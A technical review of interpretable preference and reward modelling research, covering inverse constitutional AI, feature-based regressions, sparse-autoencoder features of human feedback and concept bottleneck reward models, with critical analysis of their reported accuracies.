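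In this invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk and wants a short reply. Answer A is "Six minutes." Answer B gives the same time in three paragraphs about egg sizes and altitude. The constitution has three principles, in this order:

1. Select the response that gives more detail.
2. Select the response that is more concise.
3. Select the response that uses more direct language.

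The votes are B, A, A. Majority vote picks A and priority vote picks B. An LLM judge probably picks A because the user wanted a short reply, although none of the principles mentions the user's wishes.

If answer A were changed to "Sixty minutes," the votes would stay the same, so majority vote would still pick A and priority vote would still pick B. A competent judge would switch to B, because A would now be wrong. The judge would look like the best executor of this constitution, but it would have decided both cases on considerations that aren't in the constitution.

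### Coverage and accuracy of a single principle

A principle's coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies, according to the annotator. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs on which its vote matches the human label. Neither number reliably predicts how much the principle will help.

The constitution that DeepSeek v3.1 Chat produced for AlpacaEval is an extreme case. Its principles had a median accuracy of 100% on the training data, but their median coverage was 0.4%, or about two of the 520 training pairs. A rule that narrow, such as one about hashtags, can reach 100% accuracy by being right twice. More than half of the principles didn't apply to any of the 128 test pairs.

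Clifford and colleagues built each constitution one principle at a time to avoid filling it with near-copies of one good principle. At each step, they added the principle that most improved the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs, until the constitution had 30.

### Counting votes against asking a judge

The experiment used three datasets of human choices (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat). Chatbot Arena and PRISM each had 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs. Each of the 18 configurations combined one dataset with one model, which wrote the principles, voted on them and acted as the LLM judge.

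Clifford and colleagues refined the Findeis and colleagues method into ICAI+ and compared its principles with ordinary ones generated by the original method. The table gives average held-out accuracy and inter-executor agreement, the share of test pairs on which two executors pick the same answer.

| Executor | Accuracy, ordinary principles | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with LLM judge, ordinary | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI+ |
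|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With ordinary principles, the LLM judge beat majority vote by 3.8 points on average. Each figure has an error margin of about two points, but the judge won in 17 of the 18 configurations and tied in the other. These aren't 18 independent results, because configurations that use the same dataset share test pairs.

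The judge and the majority vote picked different answers on 26.6% of pairs. Combined with their accuracies, this means the judge was right in about 57% of these disagreements and the majority vote in 43%. So the judge followed a noticeably different rule that was right slightly more often, rather than simply correcting the vote's mistakes.

The gap was widest for GPT-5.4-nano on PRISM. Counting its votes on the ordinary principles gave 59.0% accuracy, while the same model reached 69.3% as a judge with the same list. Some of that difference may come from voting errors by a weak model that had to apply many principles separately. But the votes are the only record of what each principle implied for each pair, and they don't explain the judge's score.

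Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's implicit policy and not from the constitution. They asked the judge which response was "better overall" on the basis of the principles, and this wording allowed it to apply that policy.

The 3.8-point gap is only a rough measure of what the judge adds. Selecting principles to suit majority vote on the training pairs made majority vote overfit. Its accuracy fell from 69.5% in training to 60.7% on the test, while the judge's fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. The appendix also tests constitutions whose principles were ranked individually by correct votes minus incorrect votes. Its averages appear to cover only the four models outside the GPT-5.4 family. For those models, the judge beat majority vote by 3.0 points with the original selection and 1.4 points with the simpler ranking.

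The judge may also have had more information. Its template in the appendix includes the user's prompt, while the annotator's template includes only the two samples and the rules. Unless the samples included the prompt, the annotator couldn't tell that the user in the egg example wanted a short reply.

### Rewriting the principles

ICAI+ changes how the algorithm finds principles before any executor uses them. It tests each candidate on up to 100 training pairs and treats it according to the result. In most configurations, the rules were:

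- discard a principle that applies to fewer than 2% or 4% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset;
- discard a principle with accuracy below 55%;
- rewrite a principle with accuracy between 55% and 65%;
- accept a principle with accuracy of 65% or more as it stands.

To rewrite a principle, the language model is given pairs the principle got wrong and pairs it got right. The model must add a condition or exception that fixes the errors without losing the correct answers. One rewritten principle favours concrete details about features, except when the prompt asks for brevity or a simplified format. In a separate test, majority votes using only rewritten principles were more accurate than votes using only principles that had passed without a rewrite.

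The refined principles (ICAI+) were less accurate on training pairs but generalised better. Averaged over the 18 configurations, ordinary principles were 71.5% accurate on training pairs and 59.6% on test pairs, compared with 65.9% and 62.4% for ICAI+. Mean coverage on the training pairs rose from 14% to 51%, so a typical vote drew on many more principles.

This nearly closed the gap between the executors, with majority vote reaching 64.6% and the judge 65.5%. The remaining difference comes entirely from GPT-5.4-nano, and without that model both executors average about 66%. Developers may therefore be able to use a decision rule that people can trace without losing accuracy relative to an LLM judge.

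With ICAI+, the judge and the majority vote were equally accurate but disagreed on 21.6% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. An auditor who read the constitution and counted votes would predict the judge's overall accuracy well but get its choice wrong on more than one pair in five.

The refinement may also have moved some of the hidden judgement from the executor to the annotator. One ICAI+ principle favours the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy. To apply it, the annotator has to weigh correctness, completeness and length against each other, which is much of what a judge does when it picks the better answer. When uncertain, the annotator is also instructed to choose the text that "fits better overall". Each vote may therefore contain an opaque judgement, even though the final count is easy to follow. A similar problem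 arises in reward models that score named concepts before they predict a preference.

### Why a small decision tree counts badly

LightGBM can learn from the labels how much each principle matters and how principles interact, but it did no better than majority vote. With ICAI+, both scored 64.6%. Either a cleverer way of combining these votes would add little, or a few hundred training pairs aren't enough to find one.

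The single decision tree did worse than majority vote, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They prove that a decision tree which computes an exact majority over $d$ votes, where $d$ is odd, needs at least

$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

leaves, a leaf being an end point where the tree gives its decision.

The path to any leaf that outputs A must include at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could all be for B and the decision would be wrong. At most $(d-1)/2$ votes remain unchecked, so the leaf covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ combinations of votes. A wins in exactly half of all combinations, or $2^{d-1}$. Dividing $2^{d-1}$ by $2^{(d-1)/2}$ gives the minimum number of leaves.

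For 29 principles the minimum is 16,384 leaves, far more than the number of training pairs in any of the datasets. Priority vote over the same principles needs only 59 leaves, because the tree can stop at the first principle that applies. A tree small enough to read or to avoid overfitting will therefore tend to resemble a priority list.

The experiment supports this. With ICAI+ principles, the decision tree matched priority vote on 95.5% of test pairs but majority vote on only 83.7%. The tree also scored lower than majority vote on the training pairs, 67.2% against 70.2%, as one would expect from a rule too simple to fit the data. However, the lemma concerns exact majority over every possible combination of votes, and a small tree could still approximate a majority if many principles usually voted the same way. The selection of principles also favoured majority vote. So the lemma plausibly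 explains the tree's poor score, but it doesn't prove that trees must do badly on real preferences.

### When two models read one principle differently

Changing the executor does not change the votes. Clifford and colleagues also changed the annotator, which tests whether a principle's text determines the votes. They sampled ten principles from each of the six models and had all six models apply them to the test pairs.

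Two models agreed on whether an ordinary principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both marked it as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Refining the principles with ICAI+ barely helped, raising the second figure to 73.0%. The 73% in the paper's abstract matches this ICAI+ result rather than the one for ordinary principles. Excluding GPT-5.4-nano raises the second figure for ordinary principles to about 75%.

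Some of this disagreement is noise. When the same model evaluated the same principles again, its votes matched its earlier ones only 80.5% of the time, even with sampling randomness set to zero. Suppose each model has a usual vote in each case and randomly departs from it 11% of the time. That would produce the 80.5%, and two models' usual votes would have to agree about 86% of the time to produce the 72.2%. This is only a rough estimate, because real noise is probably concentrated on close pairs, but it suggests that inconsistency within a model matters at least as much as differences between models.

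Models still disagree when the principles are longer and more carefully written. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete OpenAI model spec, a detailed public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

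In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to such differences in interpretation rather than oversights. They generated the requests to set values against each other, so agreement on everyday requests may be higher.

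Differences between judge models can also depend on the rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that judge models gave a broad reading to a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, but most gave a narrow reading to a rule about being ethical and avoiding racism and sexism. Calling one model strict and another lenient therefore wouldn't be enough to predict how they will apply a given constitution.

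The models may reach similar accuracy even with different constitutions. On PRISM, DeepSeek's ordinary principles favour responses that understand the user's concern or stay in character, while GPT-4o-mini's favour cash-flow advice and more detailed cleaning steps. When each model judged by its own list, DeepSeek scored 65.7% and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were close. When majority vote replaced the judges, the scores were 65.2% and 60.8%, so the close match depended partly on the judges.

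### Which principle wins a conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* measured how people and models choose between conflicting principles. The researchers took 21 principles that an earlier project had collected from the public, and GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured in pairs from two safety datasets. At least two principles favoured opposite answers on 15–20% of pairs. The researchers used the choices on those pairs to work out which principles each decision-maker put first.

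The researchers then counted how often two decision-makers ranked a pair of principles in opposite orders. Random rankings would differ on about half the pairs. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, two reward models that they had trained on the human choices differed from the annotators on 14% and 21% of pairs. GPT-4o differed on 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37% and DeepSeek-V3 on 53%. The standard errors are about five or six points. The gap was smaller on the other dataset, where both reward models differed on 16% of pairs and the three LLM judges on between 16% and 25%. A reward model can learn from the labels how people weigh conflicting principles, but an LLM judge given only a list of principles has to use its own weighting.

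Changing the principles' weights wouldn't be enough to predict every human choice. On the harmlessness data, when at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, people still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time. An executor that always follows such unopposed votes gets those pairs wrong, whatever weights it uses. GPT-4o went against its own unopposed votes less than 1% of the time.

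Other LLM judges give overall verdicts that depart much more from their own scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) has a judge score answers on each criterion of a rubric and also give an overall verdict. A regression then predicts the verdict from the scores, including their squares and interactions. The scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Random variation in the verdicts also lowers these figures, so unwritten criteria don't account for all of the unexplained variation.

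### The missing default judge

Clifford and colleagues don't report a default judge or a reward model in the main results or the appendices. Their study therefore measures how much accuracy depends on the executor, but not how much less accurate a constitution is than an opaque model. It also can't show how close the LLM judge would have come to its 64.5% without any principles.

This share could be large, since GPT-4o scored 72.6% on AlpacaEval as a default judge in the earlier study. In Clifford and colleagues' study, it scored 64.1% on AlpacaEval with 30 ordinary principles and 68.0% with 30 refined ones. The test pairs differ, and a score on 128 pairs has a standard error of about four points, so the scores aren't directly comparable across the two studies.

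## Regression on written features of the answers

An LLM judge can ignore the constitution it is given, and its verdict doesn't show whether it did. A regression, by contrast, multiplies a score for each described feature of an answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone with the scores and weights can reproduce its predictions by hand, so any opaque judgement must come from how the features were scored.

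### Fourteen scores and a weighted sum

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues applied this design to preference pairs in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023). They wrote 13 features in advance, including helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability, sufficient detail and excessive length. For each feature, a language model reads the prompt and one answer, then scores the answer from 1 to 10. The answer's length in tokens is a fourteenth feature.

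They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data, subtract answer B's scores from answer A's, and fit a logistic regression to the differences:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c \big[r_c(x,A) - r_c(x,B)\big]\Big)$$

Here $r_c$ is the score on feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of the reward model's score. The regression learns only 14 weights from the preference data.

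In one example from Go and colleagues, the question is what someone can create with Java programming. The first answer explains in a sentence that Java is a language for creating computer applications. The second is "Robots". The paper lists GPT-3.5's scores for both answers on five of the features. After the scores are multiplied by the fitted weights, factual accuracy adds 0.42 to the first answer's lead, sufficient detail 0.23, helpfulness 0.17 and attention to context 0.10. Readability adds nothing because the answers tie on it. The total lead of 0.93 gives the first answer a 72% chance of winning, before counting the other nine features.

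In the breakdown, factual accuracy contributes most, even though "Robots" is a true answer, if a useless one. GPT-3.5 seems to have marked a bad answer down on every feature, including accuracy. Across the dataset, the features mostly rise and fall together, as they would if GPT-3.5's general impression of an answer affected every mark.

That overlap makes the weights hard to interpret. Go and colleagues also used Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to score the same features. The weight on readability was +0.184 with GPT-3.5 and −0.120 with Flan-T5-XL. The weight on helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037, while the weight on attention to context rose from 0.043 to 0.420. The annotators and the feature descriptions hadn't changed, so the readability weight can't simply measure how much people care about readability. When two features carry similar information, a regression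 can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Go and colleagues compare their regression with a standard preference model, an opaque reward model they made by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL on the preference pairs. They don't report held-out accuracy, the natural measure for this comparison, for either predictor. Instead, they test what happens when a developer uses each one to select answers.

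Using a reward model to select answers can expose errors that barely affect its accuracy on test pairs. Suppose the model greatly overrates answers containing some rare phrase. The phrase may appear in too few test pairs to lower accuracy much. But when the model picks the best of 256 candidates, at least one is much more likely to contain the phrase, and the model will probably choose it. Researchers call this failure overoptimisation.

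To measure it, Go and colleagues treated the scores of an existing reward model, trained on more data, as the truth. They fitted each predictor to training pairs labelled by this "gold" model. A small language model then wrote up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts. For increasing values of $n$, they kept the answer out of $n$ that the predictor scored highest and checked whether the gold score rose along with the predictor's score.

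They ran this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by votes. The first two numeric columns give the rank correlation between the gold score and the predictor's score as $n$ increases. A value of 1 means the gold score rose at every step.

| Predictor | Gold correlation, HH-RLHF | Gold correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
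|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

On SHP, stronger selection kept raising the standard model's own score but brought almost no consistent gain in the gold score. The regression on Flan-T5-XL's marks did much better, and the comparison is fair because both predictors use the same underlying network and selected from up to 256 answers. The GPT-3.5 version selected from at most 16 because of its cost, so its near-perfect correlations come from an easier test. The gold model is also a neural network, so the experiment doesn't show directly that people would have liked the selected answers.

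The win rates come from a separate test with predictors trained on the human labels. Each predictor chose the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared that answer with a random one from the same 16. The 15-point difference between Flan-T5-XL's features and the standard model on HH-RLHF is more than three standard errors. The difference on SHP is well within the noise.

The opaque reward models that served as the gold standard, which had more training data, did about as well as the GPT-3.5 features on HH-RLHF. An appendix reports that they scored 82.9% on HH-RLHF and 61.9% on SHP in the same win-rate test. The features seem to help most when labels are scarce. When Go and colleagues trained pairs of predictors on separate samples, the feature regressions gave consistent scores from about 500 preference pairs onwards, while the standard models still disagreed.

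Another appendix tests how much the list of features matters. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 70.7% with helpfulness as the only feature, scored by Flan-T5-XL, 75.4% with six features and 74.2% with all fourteen. The standard errors are three or four points. Asking a language model how helpful an answer was accounted for about 12 points of the 15-point lead over the standard model. This is close to using a default language-model judge, so most of the gain came from Flan-T5-XL's existing training and little from dividing approval into parts.

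The answers were also easy to tell apart. Asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star", the small model that wrote them answered only "angel", which even a simple scorer could reject.

### Fifty features found in the text

Researchers who write the features themselves can test only the ones they think of. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) used language models to find the features instead. GPT-4o compared each of 1,000 answers with five random others and proposed five features that set it apart. The algorithm then used clustering to remove near-duplicates and dropped features present in fewer than 5% of the texts.

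The final step selects 50 features, one at a time, by how well they help Llama 3.1 8B predict the wording of 1,000 answers. For each answer, the model receives a list of the features that apply, and the algorithm adds whichever feature makes the answers most predictable on average. It never compares a winning answer with the losing one, so human labels affect this step only because all 1,000 answers had won their comparisons.

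GPT-4 then scored answers from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a regression combined the scores. Bravansky and colleagues did the same with the 14 hand-written features from the earlier study. This provides the missing accuracy figures for those features, although GPT-4 is a stronger scorer than the one the earlier study used.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
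|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by researchers | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

The method saves the work of writing features, but on HH-RLHF its 50 discovered features did slightly worse than 14 hand-written ones. On SHP they did two points better. A feature that helps reconstruct an answer may not help explain why someone liked it. For example, one of the ten most heavily weighted SHP features is "offers a broader perspective on job treatment", which seems more like a topic from a few Reddit threads than a general reason for upvoting a comment.

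Higher accuracy also didn't improve selection. Going from 14 to 50 discovered features raised accuracy on SHP by two points, but the win rate fell from 68.5% to 55%. Bravansky and colleagues don't give the accuracy of an opaque reward model or a default judge on these pairs, so we can't compute a recovered share. GPT-4 might have reached 68% if asked only which answer was better.

### Finding the numbers before the words

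Both of these systems start with words, which a language model turns into numbers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order. A small network first finds numerical patterns in how two answers differ, and a language model then names the patterns.

The method first uses an OpenAI model to embed each answer as a list of 1,536 numbers. It then subtracts answer B's list from answer A's to get $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$. This vector contains useful information, but no single number in it has an obvious meaning.

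The next step is a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few active features and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$z = \text{keep-largest}(W e_\Delta), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = D z$$

where the matrix $W$ turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 features and $D$ turns the features back into 1,536 numbers. "Keep-largest" sets most of the 32 features to zero, leaving about four active for an average pair. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to make the rebuilt difference $\hat{e}_\Delta$ close to the original. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, it does best if each one captures a difference that recurs across many pairs.

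Each feature's value also has a sign. If a feature tracks bulleted lists, +2 means that answer A has the lists, −2 means that B has them, and 0 means that the answers don't differ in their use of lists. The autoencoder's input doesn't include the prompt or the human label. Movva and colleagues call the features it finds "measurable preferences", because researchers can only measure a preference about something that varies between the answers in a dataset.

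To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five preference pairs on which the feature has a large value and writes a short description of the difference, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples, and the procedure keeps the best description. Finally, a logistic regression relates the human labels to the features. A separate regression for each feature estimates how much that feature changes an answer's chance of winning at a fixed difference in length.

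Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each of seven datasets. Four have appeared already: LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena), PRISM, HH-RLHF and the Reddit comments, now from a newer release of SHP. The other three are PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety; Community Alignment, a large collection in which people chose among four answers with deliberately different values; and the Tulu 3 mixture, which developers use to train open models.

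### What "most of the signal" means

Movva and colleagues state in their abstract that a small number of features account for most of the signal that black-box models achieve. Their evidence is a comparison of AUC. Given one random pair of answers that A won and another that B won, AUC is the chance that a predictor assigns "A wins" a higher probability for the first pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They report AUC separately for five of the seven datasets, omitting PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3.

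The main opaque comparator is a reward model they fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They also fitted a regression directly to the embedding differences, without the autoencoder. The recovered share below uses AUC instead of accuracy, with the reward model as the opaque predictor.

| Dataset | 32 features | Embeddings | Reward model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
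| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The five shares average 67%, the figure that Movva and colleagues give. So "most" means two-thirds on average, and it isn't true for HH-RLHF. The average share is 84% when measured against the embeddings, but that is an easier standard because the embeddings recover only 77% of the reward model's signal.

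AUC can be roughly converted to accuracy if the predictor's scores for the two kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width. The average AUCs of 0.672 and 0.766 then correspond to accuracies of about 62% and 70%, and to a recovered share of a little over 60%. For the reward model on Community Alignment, the conversion gives 70%, close to its measured accuracy of 68.6%.

In the table, AUC falls by an average of 0.063 between the reward model and the embeddings, and by another 0.030 between the embeddings and the 32 features. About two-thirds of the total drop therefore occurs before the autoencoder has found any features. Movva and colleagues also tried using up to 128 features and saw no improvement in AUC.

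Some of the missing information may be in the prompt. A regression on the answers alone has to give brevity the same weight whether the user asked for one word or an essay. On HH-RLHF, letting the embeddings of the prompt and the answers interact raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, but this left most of the gap to 0.789. Averaged across datasets, the gain was less than 0.01.

The 67% would probably be lower if Movva and colleagues had included questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They removed these because correctness may dominate people's choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The 67% also depends on the reward model, which they call an oracle, although nobody knows how close it comes to the noise ceiling. As part of their evidence that a larger model wouldn't do better, they report that a model with 8 billion parameters reached 68.7% on Community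 Alignment, only 0.1 points more than their reward model.

### Whether the words predict or only the numbers

The regression behind these AUCs uses the autoencoder's 32 numbers as input, so GPT-5's descriptions of the features don't affect the 67% figure. That figure applies to the written descriptions only as far as they match the numbers.

Movva and colleagues check this match with a score called fidelity. For each description, they use GPT-5-mini to label 300 preference pairs on which the feature is active. The label is +1 if the description fits answer A better, −1 if it fits answer B better and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's actual values. A description passes if the correlation is statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

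The mean fidelity across all seven datasets was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for about 11% (0.33 squared) of the variation in its feature's values. Some mismatch is unavoidable because three possible votes can't reproduce a graded number, and the mean appears to include descriptions that failed the test. But the test is lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which corresponds to 3% of the variation.

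The autoencoder's features were easier to describe than the alternatives. Mean fidelity fell to 0.20 when Movva and colleagues replaced them with the embedding dimensions that varied most, and to 0.13 when they used principal components, a standard way of compressing data. In the final lists, 160 of the 224 features have a description that passed, ranging from 16 of 32 on PKU-SafeRLHF to 31 of 32 on Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues use only these 160 to interpret the data. However, they say the prediction test used the sparse vectors, and they don't mention removing the features without a passing description.

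A direct test would discard the autoencoder's numbers, have a language model score new pairs from the descriptions alone, and fit the same regression to those scores. Movva and colleagues don't report an AUC for such a test. Their closest experiment used 12 selected descriptions, which GPT-5-mini applied to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several of these descriptions predicted choices on their own. For example, an informal, expressive tone raised an answer's chance of winning on LMArena and lowered it on PRISM. The experiment tested each description separately, so it doesn't show how well they predict choices together.

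The result of the full test isn't obvious. Scores based on the words would lose whatever the descriptions fail to capture, which is probably a lot, judging by the fidelity figures. But a language model reads the answers themselves, so its scores could reflect things that the embeddings missed. One hint of this is that GPT-4's scores on 14 hand-written features reached 68.9% accuracy on HH-RLHF, while the autoencoder's AUC of 0.587 on that dataset amounts to an accuracy of only about 56% by the rough conversion above. The two studies used different selections of pairs, so the difference may have other causes, but written features don't seem to be what limits prediction on HH-RLHF.

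The same distinction complicates a comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on five datasets and counted how many significantly predicted the labels. For their method, 43 of the 50 did, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. But a language model applied the Inverse Constitutional AI principles from their wording, while the autoencoder's features apparently kept their original numerical values, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between using numbers and using words.

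### Checking descriptions against people

Some annotators for Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer, and the autoencoder did not use these notes. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 check 5,000 of them against the four features most active on the same pair of answers. At least one feature matched the note in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

One annotator, for example, preferred a cycling route because "the list format" made it easier to follow, and the active feature concerned lists. GPT-5 counted a match whenever the feature and the note shared a topic, so a feature about avoiding lists would also have matched. The result shows that the features often concern things people mention, but not that they predict which answer people will choose.

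Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 of the most predictive descriptions. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The researchers judged whether the wording was clear and worth exploring, not whether it fit the data.

An accurate description of a preference can still suggest the wrong reason for it. On Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues conclude that people rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with the question. For example, one user wanted outfits for a formal event and got advice about renting clothes, and a beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about renewable energy for web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation,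 since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

The feature predicts choices correctly within this dataset. A reward model could learn the same pattern and then penalise sustainability in answers to questions about climate policy, where it is relevant. The written description lets a developer spot that risk, but the developer has to read the examples to understand the risk.

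### Preferences a developer may not endorse

On LMArena, refusing a request has the strongest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions lowers it by 14. In the pairs where the refusal feature was largest, Movva and colleagues found that the refusals were mostly appropriate and the other answer often contained toxic or sexual material. Annotators almost always chose the other answer. They still preferred sexual content after the researchers removed every pair in which either answer was an explicit refusal.

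HH-RLHF shows nearly the opposite preference about harmful requests, with answers losing 14 points for complying with a violent or illegal request. Its annotators also disliked uncertainty. Answers lost 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question, and gained 7 for giving direct advice instead of asking for clarification. Annotators may have wanted useful answers where possible, but a chatbot trained on these choices could learn to sound confident regardless. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, which combines conflicting labels about refusals.

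Movva and colleagues then flipped the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, and trained a reward model on the changed data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models on which random guessing scores 25%. The reward model's score on the safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 flipped labels. Its scores on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

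The abstract's "+37%" for safety is this difference in percentage points, and the improved model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment also doesn't compare the feature with a cruder way of finding refusals, such as searching for "I can't assist with that". It does show that a readable feature can be useful even when it isn't the best predictor. Flipping the labels deliberately made them a less faithful record of what LMArena users chose.

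Flipping the labels also changes the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains 112 points on LMArena's Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and overtakes Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models change by at least 50 points.

### A separate weight for each annotator

Using a single set of weights for all annotators ignores differences in their tastes. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varies between them. They assumed that the individual weights for each feature follow a bell curve and estimated its mean and standard deviation.

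Annotators disagreed most about formatting. The feature for prose paragraphs instead of lists had a mean weight of −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists. But its standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature, and an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A regression with one weight for everyone will get their formatting preference backwards.

The researchers tested whether adjusting the weight on paragraphs for each annotator improves prediction. First they fitted general weights using the annotators with the fewest judgements. For each of the other annotators, they used between 1 and 16 conversations to adjust the weight on paragraphs and left every other weight unchanged. AUC on that person's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%, with the largest gain at 16 conversations. When they used only a few conversations, it helped to choose ones whose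 answers differed sharply in format.

The gain is small, but it comes from knowing who is choosing, which is information that neither answer contains. It also took only one adjustable number per person. A developer can personalise formatting and leave political features alone, which would be hard to guarantee with an opaque model. Movva and colleagues accept that opaque methods of personalisation may improve prediction more. They couldn't adjust many features at once because even the busiest annotators made too few choices to estimate the weights reliably.

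## Reward models that must score named concepts first

Go and colleagues had a language model score the features and used the human choices only to fit 14 weights. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the scoring is part of the network being trained. The first stage scores the input on concepts named in advance, and the second stage predicts the label from those scores alone.

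This removes the need to prompt a language model about every feature of every answer. It also lets the preference labels change what the concept scores measure, so a network can predict well from scores that no longer measure the concepts they are named after.

### From concept scores to a reward

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied the design to preference pairs and called the result a Concept Bottleneck Reward Model, or CB-RM. It computes the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

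$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is the answer's score on concept $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that concept. A second small network sets the weights from the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a maths question than in a request for a poem. The answers can affect the reward only through the $K$ concept scores. The weights are less transparent, because a reader can see how much verbosity counted on a given prompt but not why.

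Training requires a label for the preference and a label for each concept, recording which answer is more helpful, more coherent and so on. The loss has a part for each stage:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$$

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the difference in reward. The second applies the same kind of loss to the differences in concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Laguna and colleagues weight the two parts equally by default.

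In joint training, which CB-RM uses, the developer minimises the concept loss and the preference loss together, so the preference loss changes the concept scores as well as the weights. If a politeness score that also reflects an answer's length makes preferences easier to predict, training will push the score that way as long as the preference loss falls by more than the concept loss rises. In sequential training, the developer trains the concept scorer on the concept labels alone, freezes it, then fits the second stage, which therefore cannot change the concept scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses concept-only training as its constrained setting for this reason.

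### Ten concepts and no human labels

Laguna and colleagues tested CB-RM on UltraFeedback with ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o produced all the concept scores by comparing the two answers in each pair, although one caption in the paper incorrectly describes the scores as "human-annotated".

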